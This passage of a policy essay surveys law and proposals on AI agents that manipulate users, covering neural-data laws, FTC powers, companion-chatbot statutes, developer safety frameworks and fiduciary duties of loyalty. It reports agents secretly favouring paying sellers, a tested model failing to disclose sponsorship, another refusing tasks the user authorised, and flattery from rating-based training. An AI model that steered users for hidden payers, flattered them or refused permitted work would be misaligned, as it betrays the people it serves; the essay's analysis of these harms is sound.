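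The proposal also recognises that some AI interactions can encourage compulsive use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the proposal for mainly requiring an off switch, even though companies test these features and profit from them. Of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted such features off unless people turned them on. The Commission rejected this option, partly because it would disrupt business models. An off switch seems especially weak against sycophancy, since people who like being flattered have little reason to look for one.

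### Chile, Emotiv and laws on neural data

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, later bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain, made by the American company Emotiv. He used the free version of its software, which stored his recordings on Emotiv's servers but didn't let him export them. He sued, arguing among other things that the company kept his data for research even after he closed his account. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data. A lower court rejected his claim, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court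 ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also held that research use requires specific consent, and that the authorities should examine the device before companies sell it in Chile.

The ruling shows that constitutional protection can work against a foreign company, but it concerned direct recordings from a brain. Everything a person writes is also, in a trivial sense, information derived from brain activity, but a court would probably hesitate to read the clause so broadly. Colarocco adds that Chile has put the amendment into practice unevenly.

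Several American states have added neural data to their privacy laws, starting with Colorado and California in 2024, then Montana and Connecticut in 2025. These laws all define neural data as information obtained by measuring the nervous system. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it would not cover a mood that an agent worked out from the tenant's messages.

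California's general privacy law gives users of text-based agents more protection than the new rule on brain data does. It counts as personal information any inference that a company uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or intelligence. Californians can ask a company covered by the law for such inferences about them and have their data deleted, with some exceptions.

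UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is broader than the American neural-data laws because it also covers non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states. But it is not legally binding and deals mainly with neurotechnology, so it is more useful to legislators than to someone with a complaint about an AI agent.

| Rule | Would it reach an agent that reads only text? |
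|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | Doubtful, because it centres on brain activity |
| State laws on neural data | No |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Partly, but it isn't binding |
| AI Act rules on emotion recognition | No, unless the agent also analyses something like typing rhythm |
| GDPR | Yes, with extra protection for inferences about health or politics |
| California's general privacy law | Yes, including for psychological inferences |

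### American consumer law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices in commerce, whatever technology a company uses. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

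An agent that presents itself as working for the tenant while a landlord pays for its advice looks like plain deception. The unfairness test could work too, and it is easier to use than the AI Act against a slight but widespread bias, because the FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Neither test helps much with politics. If an agent slants its summary of a planning file and nobody buys anything, there may be no commercial practice to challenge, and in the United States the company could also claim that the Constitution protects its political speech.

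The FTC has used its powers against manipulative design. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. That month the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they make money from people's engagement. This was an inquiry, and the FTC didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

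In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million because the company lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no working age checks. This is the nearest European penalty to one for manipulation, but it also didn't test whether the chatbot's emotional appeals were manipulative. Regulators may prefer such cases because it is much easier to prove that an age check is missing than that a chatbot distorted someone's decision.

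American courts have also begun to consider whom an agent acts for. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a temporary order that had restricted Perplexity's shopping agent on Amazon. Legal 500 reports that, on the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The case was about computer access, not manipulation, but it matters for users' choice of agent because if shops could block every agent except their own, users might be left with agents that serve the seller.

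### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a way to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer them to crisis services. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to publish their procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. Operators must give users they know to be minors reminders every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation,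 whichever is more.

These laws mostly deal with self-harm and with people mistaking an AI for a human. Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are unlikely to do much about flattery, since labelling replies as AI-written didn't weaken flattery's influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part.

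It isn't always clear whether a personal agent counts as a companion. New York's definition covers systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue, but excludes systems designed and marketed mainly to make people more efficient. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. An agent that only books trains would fall outside both laws, while one that also discusses its user's quarrels every evening might fall under either.

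Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, in force since May 2025, addresses conflicts of interest. Operators must label any advertising in the conversation, and they may not use what a user tells the chatbot to decide which advertisements to show her or how to present them. The second rule goes beyond disclosure by removing the advertising benefit of knowing that a user is distressed. But it applies only to chatbots that offer something like therapy.

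### What developers test before release

Leading developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI began tracking persuasion in December 2023 under its first Preparedness Framework, its policy on such risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models acting autonomously. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using them for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

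The tests OpenAI used before it changed the framework measured whether a model could persuade or trick a person or another model in a short exchange. In one, people compared a model's arguments with human replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In another, a model tried to get a second model to give it money, and in a third it tried to make its partner say a secret word without realising. These tests couldn't show whether an agent would leave a good flat off a shortlist, so they would have missed much of the risk even if OpenAI had kept them.

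In October 2025 OpenAI said its standard safety testing of future models would also check whether they encourage emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships or well-being. This test is closer to how people use agents every day, although it concerns dependence more than steering users.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI on persuasion when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. An agent that secretly favoured one landlord would fall far below that threshold.

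In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but did not commit to testing for it, because it considered the capability too poorly understood. The company has relied more on rules of conduct. It forbids customers to use Claude for manipulation. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave, it also tells Claude not to manipulate people or let businesses use it against their users' basic interests. Such rules don't guarantee the behaviour. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to disclose sponsorship.

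Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. Unlike Meta's framework, OpenAI's promise that advertisements won't affect ChatGPT's answers limits the company's conduct rather than the model's abilities.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. OpenAI therefore took on a duty to assess manipulation three months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still requires it to assess serious risks from its most advanced models.

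The code mainly addresses manipulation that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer could assess that risk properly and still learn little about how an agent handles ordinary errands, because a model that behaves well in a laboratory may start to favour sponsors once a booking company instructs it to. Detecting this requires testing the finished agent with its commercial instructions in place.

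## Which further protections have been proposed, and would they work?

A legal duty of loyalty on the companies behind agents would probably do more good than any other protection proposed so far, as long as outsiders could test whether companies kept it. It would mainly stop hidden payments from shaping an agent's advice. It would do much less about dependence or an accidental political slant, and most of the other proposals have the same weakness.

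### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they must put the interests of the people they act for ahead of their own. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when an AI agent owes no such duty. A user asks for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because its company has a deal with the seller. The user might never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who made this choice would break the duty of loyalty.

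*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that companies behind AI assistants already meet the usual test for being fiduciaries. They make decisions that affect users' welfare, users can't check those decisions, and people rely on an assistant more the longer they use it. The company also designs the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, which in Lange's view amounts to a promise to do so. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks) similarly bases fiduciary duty on how a company markets and designs its system and how users actually rely on it.

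This kind of loyalty is stricter than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because a company can breach it without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds. Similarly, a company that let the landlord's $200 influence its advice would be in breach even if flat A suited the tenant perfectly.

Lange would require companies to eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they would have to stop it from influencing the product, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who train the assistant. If that fails, they would have to give up the activity. Complying could be harder for an AI company than for a financial adviser, whose commission is separate from her advice, because the company may train the assistant on the same figures that bring in its money.

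In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would create duties of this kind. It went to the Senate's commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under the bill, people could use an agent of their choice to deal with any large platform, and the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, would bar an agent from acting in ways that benefit it at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. The agent also couldn't use her data for advertising or profiling. Users couldn't waive these duties, even by consenting, and the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine.

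The draft's wording is awkward because the landlord's $200 benefits the company, not the software. A court would probably apply the duty anyway, but Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) avoid the problem in *Designing Loyalty* by placing the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They would start with fields such as healthcare and finance, so the tenant might not be protected at first. They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough to enforce the duty, because users can't see when an agent is steering them and usually lose too little to sue over.

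Companies could accept such duties by contract without waiting for a law. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) checked the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none accepted them. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers need that promise to protect their clients' legal privilege.

Greenwood also wrote a model contract and tested GPT-4o mini, a small older model, under it in 47 scenarios. Only three scenarios included a payment from a seller, and GPT-4o mini passed every test of whether the payment had influenced it. It failed 7 of the 40 consumer scenarios overall, in some cases by refusing to do things the user had authorised. These results are weak evidence that written duties make an agent loyal. Instructions backfired with GPT-5.1 in Wu and colleagues' tests, so a company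 with a duty of loyalty couldn't rely on them and would have to test how its agent behaves.

*AI Agents are not ready* objects that no AI agent can give its user undivided loyalty, since its training, its provider's policies and instructions written by others all shape what it does. This is a good reason not to treat software as a fiduciary, but it doesn't excuse the people who write the instructions from fiduciary duties. Lange proposes that companies sharing control of an agent also share those duties.

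In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen made the classic objection to a proposal that companies such as Facebook and Google become fiduciaries for their users' data. They feared that the proposal would make people complacent about those companies' power and lead them to abandon stronger regulation. They also argued that such duties would either undercut directors' duties to shareholders or weaken fiduciary law. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) replies that corporate law would require directors to comply with a legal duty to users, so directors would have good reason to put users first.

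The reply addresses the conflict between users and shareholders better than it addresses complacency. Warner's bill combines loyalty with competition, since it would let users bring a rival's agent to a platform. But a company could advertise its registration as proof of loyalty long before anyone had checked it properly.

### Flattery and votes

It is harder to say what loyalty requires when a user asks for something that may be bad for her. Suppose the tenant tells her agent to take her side in every quarrel. Warner's draft would require the agent to follow her directions and also to avoid foreseeable harm. But it might not apply to the flattery, because its loyalty rules cover how an agent manages her accounts, purchases, content and online interactions. The rules would clearly apply only once the agent sent her flatmate an angry message.

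Lange would look at the company's reasons. Users' ratings are an imperfect guide to their interests, so training an agent on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings reward flattery and doesn't fix the problem because that would reduce engagement. So a company could let the tenant choose a flattering agent, but it couldn't make every agent flattering to keep people subscribed.

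The agent would still have to handle her request. It could be as warm as she asks, but it should tell her when it has heard only one side, and remind her of this before it sends anything in her name.

If a resident asks her agent to decide how she should vote, it must either refuse, which ignores her directions, or pick a candidate by guessing what she values. The company behind the agent is unlikely to be neutral, because governments tax and regulate AI companies. Lange's strict rule would require the agent to stop recommending candidates if its maker couldn't neutralise this conflict of interest.

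That seems too strict, since people take voting advice from trade unions. But a union's members know its interests. A loyal agent could disclose its maker's interests, ask the resident what matters to her, show her where each candidate stands and say which one best fits her stated priorities. She could then reject the priorities or the conclusion.

Even this wouldn't guarantee that she thought about it. People hand over mental work even to a perfectly faithful agent, as Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. If the resident accepts her agent's recommendation at every election without reading the reasons, she has stopped forming political judgements of her own, even though the agent has been faithful.

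### Telling users more

Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence an agent's decisions, such as a referral fee. Lange would add a continuing duty to warn users before important changes to the agent, explain the reasons and give people time to adjust. Such a warning could help someone whose agent becomes more flattering after an update.

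Disclosure looks like a weak defence against paid advice. In the book experiments, a warning and labels made little difference to how many readers chose a sponsored book. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that agents make this worse, because a consumer needs time, skill and an alternative to switch to in order to use a disclosure, and with an agent she may never see the options it rejected.

More specific wording might work better. The plain warning that Orchinik and Rand tested halved the effect of political persuasion. The tenant might pay more attention to "we earn $200 if you rent this flat" than to "Sponsored", but she would still not know about flat B.

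Disclosure could be more useful to people who compare thousands of recommendations. If an agent company had to publish which sellers pay it and how much, researchers could check whether its agent favoured them. *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), from the Prague research centre CETEP, suggests that AI companies may also need to disclose more about training data and system instructions. System instructions matter especially for agents, since they seemed to cause most of the bias in Wu and colleagues' tests.

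### Testing agents from outside

An audit could find steering that no single user would notice. Lange wants reviewers with no commercial ties to the company, access to its training data and monitoring, and the authority to publish what they find. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman have developed a procedure that companies with fiduciary duties can use to design and audit AI systems for compliance with those duties.

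Europe's experience with social media suggests that requiring audits by law isn't enough. According to CETEP, the first audits under the Digital Services Act used different methods for different platforms and often missed how recommendations changed between checks. Researchers learned more about TikTok by creating artificial users. They found that minors could still receive highly personalised commercial content that fell outside the legal definition of advertising. But platforms can block such accounts, and the results go out of date quickly.

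Artificial users would work less well for auditing personal agents, because they have no years of email or history of quarrels. Auditors could test copies of volunteers' agents, but that would expose the private messages of everyone the volunteers write to. Li's simulation showed that auditors would have to check the agent's questions as well as its recommendations.

Goodman doubts that auditors can do what Warner's draft expects. Agents' explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable, and a mistake about what a user wants can look just like favouritism. This is a serious problem when auditors judge a single recommendation. It matters much less when they compare thousands made with and without a sponsor's payment, but for that the company must give them the agent together with its commercial instructions.

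The rules on certifiers' independence in Warner's draft are also fairly weak. A certifier could not get most of its income from a single provider or platform, but all of its income could come from industry fees. Its approval would create a legal presumption that an agent complied with its duties, so a lenient certifier could make an unfaithful agent harder to challenge.

### Neural data, or anything that reveals a mind?

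Protecting only neural data would set a clear boundary, since a device either measures the nervous system or it doesn't. But eye movements and heart rate can also reveal states of mind. Magee and colleagues would therefore protect all data from bodily sensors that companies could use to infer states of mind.

Magee and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every country, based on what existing privacy laws have in common. Companies would have to get people's informed consent, collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, let people see, correct and sometimes delete their data, and keep it secure. In a survey the researchers cite, all 23 jurisdictions required security, 22 limited what companies could collect and why, and 17 required notice and opt-in consent for sensitive data. The researchers also suggest that devices should process raw data themselves or encrypt it.

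Magee and colleagues respond to the objection that their category is too broad by arguing that laws on fingerprints and facial recognition face similar uncertainty, which regulators can reduce with guidance. For personal agents, though, the category is too narrow. It covers neural data and "other biometric and biosensor data", so it would apply to a headset that tracks the tenant's gaze but not to her emails. A wider category, "mental data", includes any data that someone can process to infer a state of mind. Magee and colleagues consider their own term clearer and easier to put into law, and they are probably right, but it leaves out most of what an agent reads.

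American legislators haven't settled the matter either. Senator Schumer and two colleagues introduced a bill, printed in the Congressional Record, that would have the FTC study "neural data and other related data".

Another approach is to regulate what companies infer, whatever data they use. Pintarelli and Oxley recommend this in a World Economic Forum article that gives the consensus view of the Forum's council on neurotechnology. This approach suits agents better because an agent has to notice some states of mind to be useful. The law could let an agent infer that the tenant is exhausted and move her meeting, but forbid its maker from using the same inference to raise a price or choose an advertisement.

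The loyalty proposals already contain rules like this. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let companies use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. Warner's draft forbids advertising and profiling even with consent. That may be wiser, because people could barely tell which characteristics a short text revealed. A duty of loyalty could therefore do more for mental privacy than a new category of protected data, but it wouldn't stop the agent itself from inferring things the tenant wants to keep private.

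### A new right, or a wider reading of an old one?

The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have argued for a human right to mental self-determination, which would protect people's control over their own minds. Others think that freedom of thought already provides much of this protection. *Why we turn to AI systems*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that this freedom guards against illegitimate changes to people's opinions and supports the conditions in which people form opinions. It cites later work by Bublitz, so the two approaches may be compatible.

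Courts have derived new protections from existing rights before. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court established a right to "informational self-determination" without a constitutional amendment. It reasoned that people who can't know what information others hold about them may stop using their freedoms. The ruling later influenced data protection law across Europe.

Human rights law treats the freedom to hold a thought as absolute, so governments can't weigh it against other interests. If this freedom were widened so that every advertisement that worked on people's feelings violated it, courts would have to ban much ordinary advertising or weaken the protection. Lawmakers could instead create a new right with exceptions, but they would first have to agree on when influence takes away someone's control, and philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is.

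The tenant probably couldn't use either right directly against the company behind her agent. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that the relevant rights in the EU's Charter don't bind companies as ordinary regulation does. But these rights could still affect how courts interpret that regulation. For example, a judge might rely on freedom of thought to decide that an agent can cause "significant harm" under the AI Act by distorting a person's political judgement, even if that person loses no money.

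### Teaching models less about human weaknesses

In November 2025, Skladany proposed limiting the data about human weaknesses that companies can use to train AI. A model trained on less data about bias, loneliness or sales tricks might be worse at manipulating people, whether its instructions came from the agent's maker, a campaigner or a fraudster.

The evidence only partly supports this proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive by using records of earlier conversations, so data on what has persuaded people can be powerful. But much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from producing information quickly, and models can learn to flatter from ordinary ratings, without data explicitly about people's weaknesses.

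Removing the subject from training data would also be very hard, since novels, letters and online forums are full of it. An agent needs the same knowledge to recognise a scam or notice that its user is in distress. A narrower rule could forbid companies to train agents on records of which messages got people to buy or stay subscribed. This would target the most suspicious use of the data without limiting the agent's general understanding of people.

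### Making people think, and letting them control memory

Some designs would make users do part of the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people write their own view before they see an agent's recommendation. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, also from the Centre for Future Generations, describes some evidence that this order helps. People who wrote essays on their own before using AI had better recall and wrote better essays with it than those who relied on it from the start. Programmers who asked an AI for explanations while learning a new language also understood the language better than those who asked for solutions.

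But making people look harder at an agent's work doesn't always help, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their display of an agent's assumptions. People may also switch off features that slow them down. They would probably tolerate a pause before signing a lease or sending a political comment, but not before buying every train ticket.

A user could also control what her agent remembers. Greenwood's model contract comes with a file in which she sets her spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. Lange proposes that companies preserve users' history when changing an assistant and, where possible, let users take it elsewhere. Being able to move this history could make it easier to leave an agent that has accumulated a year of passwords, contacts and habits. Magee and colleagues note that a right to correct data is more useful for faulty inferences than for raw measurements,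 which suggests that the file should include the agent's inferences about the user as well as her instructions.

Control over a file has limits, because even if a user deletes everything, a model can infer a new profile of her from the next conversation. Few people may look at the file, just as few Habermolt users corrected their agents. A portable profile would also be valuable to a thief, and to any new agent company that wanted to know a customer's weaknesses on the first day.

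### Cognitive agency and cognitive integrity

Two European projects published proposals in 2026 that start from people's ability to think for themselves. CETEP calls this cognitive agency, meaning people's control over the capacities they use to form, assess and revise beliefs. It proposes that the EU widen its definition of manipulation to include "careless influence", which is influence aimed at a goal without regard for whether it shows people genuine reasons. This would cover personalised influence that builds up over many exchanges, even if no single answer looks manipulative.

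The gap may be smaller than CETEP suggests, because the AI Act already covers unintended manipulation, and a wider definition wouldn't remove the requirement of significant harm. A wider definition might also cover a lot of ordinary advertising, which rarely tries to give people the best reasons. It is easier to support CETEP's other proposals, which are better access for researchers and more teaching about how AI produces answers and how to weigh evidence. Even a short warning helped in Orchinik and Rand's experiment.

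The Centre for Future Generations uses the term cognitive integrity for the capacity to think, decide and act with autonomy. It wants regulators to use this as a shared standard when they enforce the EU's technology laws. It also wants companies to evaluate how their systems affect people's thinking and behaviour. Finally, it wants the law to treat vulnerability as a matter of degree. Everyone is open to flattery and distraction, but someone who is ill, very young or newly alone may be more so. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't count loneliness as one, so this last change would help people the ban leaves out.

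Its proposal for collective lawsuits may be the most practical. A group could bring a claim with evidence that a design feature harms users in general, even if no member could prove how it had affected her. Experiments are well suited to producing this evidence because they compare groups. A court would still have to decide who should receive any damages when some members of the group had lost nothing.

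Evaluations would be harder to get right because there is no agreed test of cognitive integrity, and the Centre itself says that researchers still need to develop the benchmarks. It argues that governments should therefore require access to data now, because social media companies have told courts that the research is inconclusive while withholding data that could settle the question. That argument holds even for people who expect the harms to be small.

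### Could the rules restrict the freedom they protect?

Cognitive liberty includes the freedom to use tools that change how one thinks, so a rule that limits AI agents could infringe it. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, make a version of this objection on behalf of people who have close or lengthy exchanges with AI. They argue that regulators and companies treat such users as deluded without showing that they are. Many of these users know what they are talking to, and some, including some autistic people and people recovering from trauma, may have no easier way to think something through. If these users object to being called deluded, others may treat the objection as another symptom of delusion.

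Bye and Kuhlmann point to China, which in 2026 banned companies from engineering emotional dependence. Major platforms responded by removing companion features altogether, and millions of people lost the conversations they had built up. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o affected an estimated 800,000 users, and commentators treated many of their complaints as proof of dependence.

They don't deny that companies can exploit people, but they distinguish rules that limit a product from interventions that correct how a person understands her own experience. This distinction answers much of the liberty objection. A ban on secret commissions leaves the tenant free to think as she chooses, and it makes her freedom to use an agent more valuable because her own aims are more likely to guide the agent.

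The objection is stronger against rules imposed on users for their own good, such as compulsory pauses, reminders that an AI isn't human or limits on long conversations. When a company changes its product because it thinks it knows what is good for users, Lange would require a stronger justification and, where possible, alternatives. An adult could then turn off a pause she found patronising. Children and people in crisis might need firmer limits, but that doesn't justify imposing those limits on everyone.

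Protection can also intrude on privacy. Lange's duty of care would require companies to look for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice, such as growing isolation. He acknowledges that this requires a company to observe people more closely, which gives it more power over them. The company could reduce the intrusion by studying patterns across many users without building a file on each one, but it would then be less able to help someone who was becoming isolated.

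Warner's draft raises two liberty problems. Because nobody can waive the duties, a user couldn't choose a free agent that makes money from her data. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees, which some people can't afford. Companies could still sell advertising that doesn't use personal data, but it would probably earn less. The draft also counts someone who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use the platforms' new interfaces. That burdens the people trying hardest to keep control of their own tools.

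### Harms that no single proposal reaches

Most of these protections would not stop an accidental political slant. No one has paid for it, so there is no commission to disclose, and each agent may be following its user's instructions as well as it can. Auditors might find that an agent consistently described new housing more warmly than forests, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a neutral description. Few people would want a government to decide that, and a company may benefit from a particular answer.

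Dependence is just as hard to prevent, because the better an agent is, the more reason people have to rely on it. Even if the agent were loyal, private and carefully audited, the tenant could lose the ability to read a contract herself after letting it read every one for her. Designs that make her think would help only if she kept them switched on, and moving her data to another company would leave her just as dependent on the new agent.

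Loyalty to users also doesn't protect the people who receive what an agent writes. If a campaigner asks for a different misleading letter to each household, an agent that puts its user first may write them very well. Warner's draft forbids foreseeable harm to the user but not to other people. Limits on training data might make the letters less effective, and the law could punish some deception, but a household might have no way of knowing that its letter had been tailored.

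Some harms arise only when many people use agents that work as intended. For example, residents' agents may send the council more comments than it can read. A duty that each company owes to its own users can't prevent this, because no company has treated its users badly.
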